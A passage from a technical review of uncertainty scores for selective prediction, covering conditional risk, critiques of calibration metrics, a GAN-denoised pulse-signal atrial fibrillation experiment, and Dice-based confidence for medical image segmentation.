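Let r(x) be the true conditional risk of the output for input x. Franc and colleagues prove that, at any coverage, delivering the outputs with the lowest r gives the lowest possible selective risk, which agrees with Hofman and colleagues' result. This is because swapping a delivered output for an equally common withheld one with a lower r reduces the average loss and keeps the coverage the same. The result holds for any loss on single instances and for any classifier, including one that doesn't choose the best action.

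Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score *proper* if an instance with a lower r always has a lower score. A proper score doesn't need to be in units of loss, which is why the indicator in the table could be so badly calibrated and still be the best possible for choosing which outputs to withhold.

Even a proper score won't rank single losses perfectly, because a trace with a 0.04 probability of being misleading sometimes misleads, and a trace with a probability of 0.30 is usually faithful. If the table had described five single outcomes instead of five large groups, its order could easily have been luck.

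Although nobody observes r, a model can learn it from single losses. Franc and colleagues fit a function to the losses ℓ that a classifier incurs on labelled examples, by minimising the average of

(ℓ − r̂(x))²

The mean minimises squared error, so with unlimited data and no restrictions on r̂, the best fit is r. In practice, the fit at each input must also use data from similar inputs, so its accuracy depends on whether their risks are also similar.

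### Checking a model's estimate of its own loss

If a model supplies a belief p, its own estimate of the loss from the best action is h[p]. To check this estimate against the world, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the score

s(p, z) = ℓ(a\*, z)

where a\* is the best action under p and z is the outcome that actually occurred. Unlike the s in the calibration formula, this is an incurred loss.

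We can also compare p with a reference distribution p_eval, which represents how outcomes really vary. Write a\*_eval for the best action under p_eval. The discrepancy d is the excess loss due to wrong beliefs, which was 2 − 1 = 1 for the 1,000 traces:

d(p, p_eval) = E[ℓ(a\*, z) − ℓ(a\*_eval, z)] = E[s(p, z)] − h[p_eval]

The expectations are under p_eval.

Single outcomes are enough to estimate the average score, but h[p_eval] depends on which instances we treat as alike. Its value was 1 for the 1,000 traces because we assumed that nobody could tell the 200 misleading ones from the others. If an expert could pick them out, the best policy would be to discard those 200 and use the rest. The average loss would then be 0.2 and the discrepancy 1.8. The reference can also be wrong, whether it comes from a human expert, a sensor or a computer program.

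According to the paper, h[p] is a principled estimate of the real expected loss when the model directly approximates the reference distribution and the goal is to minimise the estimate's squared error. The best estimate may differ under another criterion. In the earlier example, three classifiers gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 that a label was wrong. The best estimate is the mean, 0.40, under squared error and the median, 0.30, under absolute error.

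Even when these conditions hold, the estimate may be inaccurate because it relies on the model's own predictions of how it might be wrong, so it still needs to be checked against external evidence.

One practical test is to train a second model on labelled examples to predict the first model's losses. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove that the second model can beat the first model's own estimate of those losses only if the first model's probabilities are wrong in some identifiable way. If the second model is given only those probabilities, a better prediction reveals ordinary miscalibration. If it is also given the inputs, a better prediction can reveal groups of inputs for which the probabilities are wrong, even if they are right on average. In experiments, the second model's advantage grew with the size of these errors.

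For squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome, the effect of a wrong probability is easy to calculate. If the model reports p and the true probability is q, its expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The first term is the model's estimate of its expected loss. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, this estimate is 0.09, but the true expected loss is 0.33. With p = 0.5, the second term is zero and the expected loss is 0.25 whatever q is. A model that always reports 0.5 therefore predicts its expected loss exactly, even though its output carries no information about the outcome. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest testing with several losses whose blind spots differ.

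### Scoring uncertainty without ground truth

The metrics that Pignet and colleagues describe as ground-truth-free do not require the true uncertainty of each instance, but they do require its true outcome, so they still need labelled test examples. One such metric is the probability that a correctly classified instance has a lower uncertainty score than a misclassified one. Pignet and colleagues prove that a score maximises this metric exactly when it ranks instances by their true probability of misclassification. This result supports testing with ordinary labels, provided that the test examples come from the same distribution as the cases that matter.

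*Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty methods for language models, argues more pessimistically that, without a way to observe true uncertainty, the field can only validate its methods internally. Pignet and colleagues' theorem suggests that this claim is too strong where labels are reliable. But *Position* also points out that a question can have several correct answers, and that changing the threshold for counting an answer as correct can change which uncertainty method ranks best.

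Other proposals use no outcomes and rely on an assumption instead. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) estimates a classifier's error rate from how often two separately trained copies disagree. This assumes that the share of copies choosing a label matches the share of cases where that label is correct. If 70 per cent of copies label a group of recordings "fibrillation", and 70 per cent of those recordings contain it, two random copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and a random copy is wrong with the same probability. If only 40 per cent of the recordings contain fibrillation, the copies still disagree 42 per cent of the time, but the error rate is 54 per cent.

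The method therefore assumes that the copies are calibrated as a group. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that this calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when a warning would be most useful. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, assume that a weaker but calibrated reference model is available. In their example, a strong model gives an investment a 10 per cent chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70 per cent chance in the other half, an average of 40 per cent. The reference model always gives 50 per cent. Because the averages differ, the strong model can't be calibrated if the reference model is. Under squared error, the smallest correction raises the strong model's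 forecasts to 20 and 80 per cent, which lowers its expected squared error by 0.01 without using any observed outcomes. The method also improved the calibration of language models on multiple-choice questions. But it detects only contradictions between the two models. If the reference model had always given 40 per cent, the method would have changed nothing, even if both models were wrong.

For noisy images and signals, the missing information can come from the physics of the measurement. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) replaces the unknown clean image with Stein's unbiased risk estimate. In the simplest case, the measurement y is the clean image plus independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance σ² in each of n pixels. If x̂(y) is the denoised image, the estimate of its squared error is

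‖x̂(y) − y‖² − nσ² + 2σ² div x̂(y)

The last term measures how much each output pixel changes when the corresponding input pixel changes slightly. If a denoiser returns its input unchanged, the first term is zero, div x̂(y) is n, and the estimate is nσ², which is the expected energy of the remaining noise.

This checks a single output, but only its squared error, and only if the noise model is right. The estimate is correct on average over the noise but can still be wrong for a particular image. It has further problems when the instrument can't measure everything in the scene. *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) discusses a version that compares the restored and true images as the instrument would record them. In that comparison, an invented detail that the instrument couldn't have recorded adds nothing to the estimated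 error.

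## An experiment that uses a downstream classifier

With a downstream classifier, we can check the label even if we can't check the signal it is based on. Bench scored individual denoised pulse signals this way. Withholding the signals with the least certain labels improved the results on the rest, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from detecting bad denoising.

### Judging generated data by a classifier

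Researchers had already used classifiers to judge whole sets of generated data. In *How good is my GAN?* (2018), Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari did this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates examples and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their GAN-test score is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. It is low if the generated images are unrealistic, but a generator that had memorised one training image would score very well. Their GAN-train score is the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real ones, so it also falls if the generated images lack variety. *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) describes the same two tests for time series.

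These tests can reveal faults that general measures of realism miss. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier only on images from BigGAN-deep, a leading generator at the time. The classifier's accuracy on real images was 27.9 per cent lower than that of one trained on real images, and two standard measures of realism did not predict such results. However, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) warns that classifier-based measures depend heavily on the choice of classifier.

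A related statistical test trains a classifier to tell two sets of data apart and treats accuracy above chance as evidence that they differ. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) shows that in a simple case with two normal distributions, this test is as powerful as the best possible test, up to a constant factor. But for a denoiser, it would also detect differences that have no effect on the diagnosis.

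Bench contributes a score for each output and justifies it with decision theory. GAN-test treats the label that the generator was told to produce as correct. Bench's experiment instead takes the correct label from an electrocardiogram of the same person, so a realistic trace counts as an error if the classifier predicts the wrong rhythm from it.

### The experiment

The signals come from DeepBeat, the dataset that Torres-Soto and Ashley assembled for their detector. Each recording is 25 seconds of filtered signal from a wrist-worn device. A classifier had already been trained on 106,249 of these recordings to detect atrial fibrillation, and the test set contained 15,377 recordings from other people.

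Bench scaled the signals to between 0 and 1, then added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It trained a GAN on pairs of noisy and original signals to turn the noisy signal into the original. The training penalised outputs that the discriminator could distinguish from real signals and, with a weight of 100, outputs far from the original. The classifier then labelled the denoised test signals without retraining.

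The indicator for each denoised signal is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification with approximate variational learning for wearable photoplethysmography prediction tasks* (Bench, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. The classifier outputs a mean and a variance for each label's score. The program draws many random scores from these distributions, converts them to probabilities and averages those probabilities. It then computes the entropy of the average, on a scale where even odds have an entropy of 1.

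| Test signals | AUC | F1 | Sensitivity at 80% specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Noisy | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Denoised | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Denoised, 75% with lowest entropy | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Denoising recovered a little over half of the AUC lost to noise, but hardly any of the lost F1. The sensitivity column gives the share of fibrillation cases the classifier finds when it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the recordings without fibrillation. It finds 71 per cent in the original signals, 45 per cent in the noisy ones and 56 per cent in the denoised ones. If the quarter of the denoised signals with the highest entropy is withheld, it finds 70 per cent of the remaining cases.

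Bench treats this last improvement as external grounding, which is reasonable because withholding a random quarter would leave the AUC at about 0.80. Entropy therefore helps predict which denoised signals will get a wrong label.

### Which decision the loss describes

Bench uses 0–1 loss on the classifier's label, which gives the familiar conditional risk of 1 − max p. In this derivation, the action is choosing a label. But the indicator is meant to help someone decide whether to use a denoised signal, which involves a different set of actions.

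One alternative is to discard the signal. If discarding it costs 0.2 and a wrong label costs 1, Chow's rule is to use the signal when 1 − max p is below 0.2. Bench instead keeps a fixed 75 per cent of signals, so it does not state the cost of discarding one.

Another option is to classify the noisy signal directly. Suppose the classifier mislabels 20 per cent of denoised recordings of a certain kind. Denoising helped if the classifier mislabels 40 per cent of the noisy versions, and did harm if it mislabels 10 per cent. The ideal indicator would be 0.2 in both cases, so it estimates the risk of relying on the label but doesn't show whether denoising helped.

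The loss also does not measure damage that leaves the label unchanged, but such damage would matter to a doctor who wants to examine the shape of each pulse.

### Entropy as a proxy

Bench uses entropy, although the derivation leads to 1 − max p. With only two labels, both measures rank the signals in the same order, so 1 − max p would have withheld the same quarter and produced the same results.

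With three or more labels, the order can change, which could affect other uses of pulse signals. For example, *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with three blood pressure classes. Someone who wanted to withhold the labels most likely to be wrong would need to use 1 − max p for that task.

Even with two labels, unequal losses can make Bayes risk and entropy rank outputs differently. For the screening clinic that assigned a loss of 10 to a missed case, a recording with a 0.05 probability of fibrillation had a higher Bayes risk than one with a probability of 0.60. Their entropies are 0.29 and 0.97, so filtering by entropy would withhold the second recording first, even though its Bayes risk is lower.

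Entropy is also on a different scale from the probability of error. A prediction with a confidence of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47, which a user could easily mistake for a 47 per cent chance of error.

### The Uncertainty Calibration Error

Bench chose entropy in order to use the Uncertainty Calibration Error (UCE), a metric that *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) defines as a counterpart to the expected calibration error. To compute it, sort N instances into bins by their entropy. Let n_m be the number of instances in bin m, err_m the share of them with a wrong label, and H_m their average entropy. For two labels, Bench uses

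UCE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |err_m − H_m / 2|

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) explains why the entropy is halved. A prediction at even odds has an entropy of 1 but an error rate of only one half. (Bench's text reverses the relationship and describes the ideal entropy as half the error rate, but the formula has it the right way round.)

Halving makes the two quantities equal at even odds and at certainty. They differ everywhere in between, even if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right:

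| Confidence | True error rate | Entropy | Half the entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the confidences of a perfectly calibrated classifier are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, its UCE is about 0.11, and more data can't reduce it. A classifier that reports a confidence of 0.9 but is wrong 23 per cent of the time has a UCE of almost zero. A somewhat overconfident classifier can therefore score better on this metric than a perfectly calibrated one.

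Thompson and Desai (2026) found the same problem with more labels in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*. They generated up to 10 million predictions for 3 and 10 classes and drew each true label from the predicted probabilities, so the predictions were perfectly calibrated. The expected calibration error approached zero as the number of predictions grew, but the UCE did not.

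This can be misleading on real pulse data. QUMPHY, the European research project that funded Bench's work, tested the same type of classifier on the original DeepBeat signals in its *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026). Recalibrating one version reduced its expected calibration error from 0.071 to 0.048 but raised its UCE from 0.046 to 0.124. The project's researchers attribute such disagreements to "deficiencies in the metric". Harris and colleagues, who include Bench, also write that it is unclear why error and entropy should be equal for a well-calibrated classifier.

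In 2025, Bench and colleagues adopted the straight line with a slope of one half as a target because it would make entropy easy to interpret, but good calibration doesn't produce that relationship.

Thompson and Desai propose the Variation Calibration Error, which compares predicted entropy with observed entropy. With two labels, it computes the observed entropy from the shares of right and wrong answers in each bin. If a classifier with a confidence of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten, both entropies are 0.47 and the calibration error is zero. But the calibration error is also zero if the classifier is wrong nine times out of ten, because swapping the two shares leaves the entropy unchanged. For Bench's purpose, it would be simpler to compare 1 − max p directly with the error rate, since both are in units of the chosen loss.

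The filtering result depends only on the order of the signals, so the flaws in the UCE don't undermine it. But because of those flaws, a low UCE would be poor evidence that a user can treat half the entropy as the probability of a wrong label.

### Confident mistakes on fibrillation

Bench also plotted error against entropy separately for recordings with and without fibrillation. In the lowest-entropy bin, the classifier mislabelled every recording that contained fibrillation. This happened with the original, noisy and denoised signals, so the denoiser can't be the only cause. Bench concludes that the uncertainty is less reliable for fibrillation cases.

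However, a perfectly calibrated classifier could produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 recordings fall in the lowest bin and the classifier gives each a 0.01 probability of fibrillation. It labels them all "no fibrillation". If its probabilities are correct, 10 of the recordings do contain fibrillation, and the classifier gets all 10 wrong, but its error rate for the whole bin is 1 per cent, as predicted. If 100 of the recordings contained fibrillation, the error rate would be ten times the predicted rate. We therefore need the number of missed cases to judge the calibration.

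Before recalibration, QUMPHY's classifiers were overconfident on the original signals, so confident mistakes are probably more common than the probabilities imply. With one method, the expected calibration error was 0.023 for recordings without fibrillation and 0.222 for recordings with it. But part of that difference could arise even with perfect calibration, because grouping recordings by their true label puts all the missed cases in one group.

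Harris and colleagues recommend checking reliability by class and by signal quality. Grouping recordings by the *predicted* label would be more useful to a wearer, who doesn't know the true one. The wearer needs to know what share of confident "no fibrillation" labels are wrong. Filtering by entropy can't reduce these mistakes, because it withholds only uncertain signals. A denoiser could add to them if it turned an irregular rhythm into a regular one, because the classifier would receive what looks like a healthy pulse.

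### Bad denoising or difficult recordings

High entropy can mean that the denoiser damaged the signal, or that the recording was hard to classify from the start. Bench tried to distinguish the two by comparing each signal's entropy before and after denoising. The correlation was 0.68, and the rank correlation was 0.59. Bench interprets this moderate correlation as a sign that entropy reflects changes made by the GAN, and suggests that entropy could be used to filter out poorly denoised signals as well as poor measurements.

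The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. Even a denoiser that restored every original signal exactly would give a correlation below 1 between the entropies before and after denoising, because noise affects the classifier's probabilities. A correlation of 0.68 shows that denoising changed the entropy, but the change could come from removing noise correctly.

A similar objection applies to the AUC, which is 0.85 on the retained signals and 0.84 on the original signals. The 0.84 includes the difficult recordings, and withholding uncertain cases would probably raise it too.

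Running the classifier on the *original* versions of the retained recordings, as a control, would settle this. If the AUC were 0.89, the filter would have raised it by 0.05 on both the original and the denoised signals, and easier recordings could explain the whole gain. If the AUC stayed at 0.84, the retained recordings would be no easier than average, and the gain would come from selecting signals that the GAN had denoised well. Bench leaves the original signals out of its evaluation, although they were available, to illustrate a situation where they are not.

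### Noise and people in the test

Bench used simple random noise because the main aim was to illustrate the method. Artefacts from real movement may cause errors that look more like a real rhythm. Bench also tested the GAN on the same kind of noise it had learned to remove. Since the originals were wrist recordings, the GAN may have learned to reproduce some real artefacts along with the pulse.

Another limitation is that the test set covers few people. According to QUMPHY, its 5,797 recordings with fibrillation come from 19 people, and its 9,580 recordings without it come from only 5. Recordings from one person tend to resemble each other, so the results for recordings without fibrillation could depend heavily on one or two people. If one of the five had unusually uncertain recordings, the filter might mostly have removed that person's data. Repeating the analysis with each person left out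 in turn would show how stable the gain is.

The two groups were also recorded in different settings. In the data that Torres-Soto and Ashley collected to develop their detector, all 107 people awaiting treatment to restore a normal rhythm had fibrillation, while none of the 41 taking exercise tests did. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise signs of exercise as well as heart rhythm, and its entropy might partly reflect how typical a recording was of either setting.

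### Other costs and F1

Bench says defining the decision cost is "trivial" in this experiment but "more challenging" without a classifier. Even with a classifier, Bench finds it "challenging to formulate a per-instance indicator of trustworthiness" for F1.

The rise in F1 from 0.66 to 0.70 after filtering is hard to interpret because the two scores come from different sets of recordings. About 38 per cent of the full test set contains fibrillation. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 would have an F1 of 0.69 on such a set. If filtering raised the share of fibrillation cases to 45 per cent while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, F1 would rise to 0.72 but balanced accuracy would remain at 0.75.

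## Experiments on segmented images, where each image has its own F1

Bench could not give a single pulse signal an F1 because each signal has only one label. In image segmentation, each image has thousands of labels, one per pixel. A model marks every pixel of a scan as lesion or background, and the pixels it marks as lesion form a *mask*. Counting the true positives, false positives and false negatives among the pixels gives that mask its own F1, which medical imaging researchers call the *Dice coefficient*.

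One minus Dice is an ordinary loss that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. It depends only on the delivered mask (the action) and the mask an expert would draw (the outcome), not on other scans in the test set. Conditional risk is therefore well defined, and the proof that a system should withhold the outputs with the highest conditional risk applies again.

Choosing Dice still involves a value judgment. Missing 10 pixels of a 20-pixel lesion lowers Dice to 0.67, while missing 10 pixels of a 1,000-pixel lesion lowers it to 0.995. This difference is reasonable if harm depends on the fraction of the lesion missed, but not if every missed pixel does the same harm.

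### Expected Dice and a shortcut

Borges, Pacheco and Silva treat each possible mask as a class. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible masks. If ŷ is the delivered mask and D(y, ŷ) is its Dice when the true mask is y, the expected Dice is

IDC = Σ p(y) D(y, ŷ), summed over all 2ⁿ masks y

They call this the *ideal Dice confidence* (IDC), and the conditional risk of the delivered mask is 1 − IDC. A segmentation model usually gives only a probability for each pixel. They therefore assume the pixels' labels are independent given the image, which makes the probability of a whole mask a product of pixel probabilities.

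Suppose an image has four pixels, with lesion probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The model marks the first two as lesion. There are 16 possible true masks, but Dice depends only on how many lesion pixels lie inside the model's mask and how many lie outside it. The table gives Dice for each combination, with probabilities in brackets.

| Lesion pixels inside the mask | None outside (0.63) | One outside (0.34) | Two outside (0.03) |
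|---|---|---|---|
| Two (0.72) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| One (0.26) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| None (0.02) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each value by its probability gives an IDC of 0.820, so the conditional risk is 0.180.

The shortcut is to take the formula for Dice and replace each true label with its probability. The result is the *Soft Dice Confidence* (SDC):

SDC = 2 Σ p_j ŷ_j / Σ (p_j + ŷ_j)

Here p_j is the probability for pixel j, and ŷ_j is 1 if the model marked that pixel and 0 otherwise. In the example, the SDC is 2 × 1.7 / (2.1 + 2) = 0.829, about 1 per cent too high. The time needed to compute the SDC grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

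Borges and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two quantities stays close to 1. Let k be the number of marked pixels, μ their average probability and λ the total probability of the unmarked pixels. Then

IDC / SDC ≥ (k + kμ + λ) / (k + 1 + (k − 1)μ + λ)

There is also an upper bound, which is an infinite sum. For the four pixels, the bounds are 0.965 and 1.020, and the actual ratio is 0.989.

The guarantee tightens as the total probability of the marked pixels, s = kμ, increases. The relative error is at most (3 − 2√2)/s, or about 0.17/s, so it falls below 1 per cent once s exceeds 17.16. Eighteen marked pixels with a mean probability of about 0.95 are enough, however large the image is. This limit on the error comes from the lower bound, and Borges and colleagues checked numerically, for s up to 10,000, that the upper bound doesn't allow a larger error.

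The bound limits the error relative to the confidence, and the same error is a larger fraction of the loss. If Dice is 0.95, an error of 1 per cent is 0.0095, almost a fifth of the loss of 0.05. In later tests on medical images, however, the guaranteed relative error never exceeded 0.44 per cent, and its average on each test set was at most 0.012 per cent.

Borges and colleagues describe the IDC as intractable because there are 2ⁿ possible masks. That is too pessimistic, because under their own assumption of independence it is enough to know the probability of each possible count, as in the table above. The same is true of expected F1 for a set of recordings. Wang and Dai (2025) use such counts in *RankSEG-RMA* to find the best mask. The number of steps in the exact calculation grows roughly with n², which is about four billion for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. That is slow but possible.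 The shortcut is much more useful for a brain scan with nine million voxels (three-dimensional pixels).

### The delivered mask and the best mask

The SDC estimates the risk of the mask the user receives, which may not be the best one available. Most systems mark every pixel with a probability above 0.5, but *RankSEG* (2022) proves that the mask with the highest expected Dice uses a cut-off that varies from image to image.

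In an example from Wang and Dai, two pixels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. The usual threshold marks only the first, for an expected Dice of 0.607. Marking both gives 0.64. The per-instance Bayes risk is therefore 0.36, and the conditional risk of the usual mask is 0.393. Wang and Dai print 0.827 instead of 0.64 as the expected Dice for marking both, but their conclusion is still correct.

### Why average pixel confidence misleads

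A common way to score a mask is to average the model's confidence over all pixels, where a pixel's confidence is the probability of its more likely label. Consider two scans of 10,000 pixels each:

- In scan A, the model marks 100 pixels with a probability of 0.55, leaves out 100 with a probability of 0.45, and gives the other 9,800 a probability of zero.
- In scan B, it marks 3,000 pixels with a probability of 0.95 and gives the other 7,000 a probability of 0.02.

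| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pixel confidence | 0.991 | 0.971 |
| Soft Dice Confidence | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The average ranks A higher, although the model is little better than guessing about where A's lesion lies, because the 9,800 easy background pixels outweigh the doubtful ones. Dice and the SDC both ignore correctly labelled background.

Average confidence is the right indicator when the loss is instead the share of wrong pixels, because the conditional risk is then exactly one minus the average confidence. This risk is 0.9 per cent for A and 2.9 per cent for B.

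### Tests with known probabilities

Borges and colleagues first tested the SDC on artificial images of 10 pixels, where they could calculate the true conditional risk. They repeated the experiment 10 times, with 5,000 images in each run. Lesions covered about a quarter of the pixels on average. They compared indicators by the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

When the model's pixel probabilities were the true ones, the area for the SDC was less than 1 per cent larger than for the best possible indicator, while the area for average pixel confidence was 17 per cent larger. Borges and colleagues excluded images with no lesion, so the artificial labels weren't quite independent, but this made little difference.

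They then added random errors to the probabilities. The SDC still ranked the images about as well as the exact calculation from the same faulty probabilities, but clearly worse than the exact calculation from the true ones. Any large improvement therefore has to come from better probabilities, not from replacing the SDC with the exact calculation.

### Six medical imaging tasks

The main experiment used existing types of segmentation model on six tasks: brain tumours, breast tumours, skin lesions, brain lesions from multiple sclerosis, the optic cup (a hollow in the optic nerve head) and bowel polyps. For three tasks, Borges and colleagues also tested images from other sources, such as different hospitals or cameras. Expert masks served as the true outcomes.

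The comparison methods included average pixel confidence and a patch score, which adds up the entropy in each small patch of the image and takes the highest total. The strongest of them was a random forest that predicts Dice from 102 features of the uncertainty map. Unlike the SDC, it needs labelled images for training. The table shows its results after training on half of each test set, averaged over 50 random splits. The last column gives the area for an indicator that ranks the masks perfectly by their actual Dice.

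| Test set (number of images) | Average confidence | Patch score | Random forest | SDC | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour (73) | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| Breast tumour (98) | 0.341 | 0.329 | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Skin lesion (1,000) | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| Multiple sclerosis (33) | 0.414 | 0.408 | 0.330 | 0.282 | 0.262 |
| Multiple sclerosis, new source (25) | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.404 | 0.338 | 0.330 |
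| Optic cup (240) | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| Optic cup, new source (1,430) | 0.270 | 0.220 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.119 |
| Polyp (164) | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Polyp, new source (636) | 0.129 | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

The SDC beat every untrained method on all nine test sets and at least matched the random forest. Adding the SDC to the forest's features gave a slightly smaller area than the SDC alone in two cases, 0.053 for skin lesions and 0.075 for polyps from new sources. Those gains are small for a method that used half the labelled images.

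For breast tumours, choosing masks by the SDC instead of average confidence reduced the area from 0.341 to 0.135. On the multiple sclerosis scans from a new source, the SDC ranked the masks almost perfectly, but the area was still 0.338 because the segmentation model was poor on those scans. No indicator could have reduced the area below 0.330.

Borges and colleagues also measured what share of images from a new source a system could deliver while keeping its average loss at the level it had on all familiar images. With the SDC, it could deliver 64 per cent of the multiple sclerosis scans, 22 per cent of the optic cup images and 61 per cent of the polyp images. With the random forest, the shares were 38, 20 and 52 per cent. With average confidence, the system couldn't reach that level of loss, whatever share it delivered.

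The 64 per cent is only 16 of 25 scans, so a few different patients could change it considerably. Finding these cut-offs also required expert masks for the new images. A hospital without such masks could rank its scans by SDC but wouldn't know where to set the cut-off.

### Scores from several networks

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of indicator on tumours, hearts, prostates and lungs, with 1 − Dice as the loss. Here too, average pixel confidence was a poor guide, usually among the worst ways to combine pixel scores. The best indicator overall was *pairwise Dice*, which needs several masks for the same scan, for example from five separately trained networks, and averages the Dice between every pair.

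Compared with the average entropy of a single network, pairwise Dice from five networks reduced the area by more than 0.1 on two datasets. Some of that improvement may come from the five networks together segmenting more accurately. Borges and colleagues didn't test pairwise Dice, and Zenk and colleagues didn't test the SDC, so these experiments don't show which ranks masks better. The SDC requires less computation because it uses only one network and one run.

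Pairwise Dice fails when the networks share a mistake. In one kidney scan, all five marked the same tissue outside the kidneys, so pairwise Dice was high even though the mask was bad. A single network that confidently marked that tissue would also have a high SDC.

Zenk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss based on the distance between the predicted and true boundaries. Pairwise Dice stayed at the top overall, but on lung scans of people with Covid-19, a method that detects unfamiliar images sometimes came first. The best indicator can therefore depend on whether a user cares about overlap or boundary position.

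*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining each image's pixel uncertainties into one score, on ten datasets including street scenes and crops. The plain average ranked last for detecting bad masks. The best score overall averaged only the most uncertain pixels, as many as the model had marked as foreground. This supports the explanation that easy background hides errors, although no score was best on every dataset.

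### The size of the loss

All these comparisons test ranking, but a user who weighs the expected loss against the effort of redrawing a mask by hand also needs that loss to be on the right scale.

In *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control*, Wundram, Fischer and colleagues (2024) tested the scale on outlining blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They estimated the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives from the pixel probabilities and put them into the formula for Dice, which gives the same expression as the SDC. The estimate's average error ranged from 0.025 to 0.072, depending on the segmentation method. The largest error came from an ensemble of networks with an average Dice of 0.913, so the error was almost as large as the ensemble's average loss of 0.087.

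Wundram and colleagues attribute such errors partly to poorly calibrated pixel probabilities, so they report a range for each image's Dice. They generate several plausible masks for the image, estimate Dice from each one and take the standard deviation of the estimates. They then use images with known masks to find how many standard deviations cover the actual error about 90 per cent of the time. If the predicted Dice is 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the multiplier is 2, the range is 0.79 to 0.91.

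Three of the five methods reached the guaranteed 90 per cent coverage, and the other two fell slightly short. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average over images and doesn't extend to a hospital with different equipment.

### Pixels that are wrong together

The bound on the SDC compares two calculations that both assume independent pixels. In real scans, neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a line of 21 pixels. The first seven are always on and the last seven are always off. The middle seven are either all on or all off, with equal probability.

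If a model marks the first 14 pixels, Dice is either 1 or 0.667, so the expected Dice is 0.833, and the SDC is 0.857. If it marks only the first seven, the expected Dice is again 0.833, but the SDC is 0.800. The SDC is therefore higher for the larger mask, although both masks have the same risk.

The error can be much larger when the model is unsure whether there is a lesion at all. Suppose a shadow covers 100 pixels and the model marks all of it. The shadow is a tumour with probability 0.6 and harmless otherwise. The expected Dice is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, while the SDC is 2 × 60 / (60 + 100) = 0.75, which implies a risk of 0.25 when the true conditional risk is 0.40. If the 100 pixels were independent, each with a probability of 0.6, the expected Dice would be about 0.75. The pixel probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them alone is also the same.

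Monteiro and colleagues built a model that generates whole masks with realistic dependence between pixels. One could estimate the conditional risk without assuming that pixels are independent by averaging the Dice between the delivered mask and many of the model's samples. For the shadow, about 60 per cent of the samples would match the delivered mask and the rest would be blank, so the average Dice would be 0.60, the correct value. Pairwise Dice can capture some of the same dependence because it also compares whole masks.

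### Scans without a lesion

When the true mask and the delivered mask are both blank, Dice is 0/0, so its value has to be chosen. Suppose a model delivers a blank mask for a scan that has a 0.9 probability of containing no lesion. If Dice is set to 1 for two blank masks, the expected Dice is 0.9 and the risk is 0.1. Borges and colleagues set it to 0, mainly because this simplifies their proofs. The risk is then 1, and a system that withholds the riskiest outputs would withhold every blank mask first, including the correct ones. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) instead leaves cases with two blank masks out of the average.

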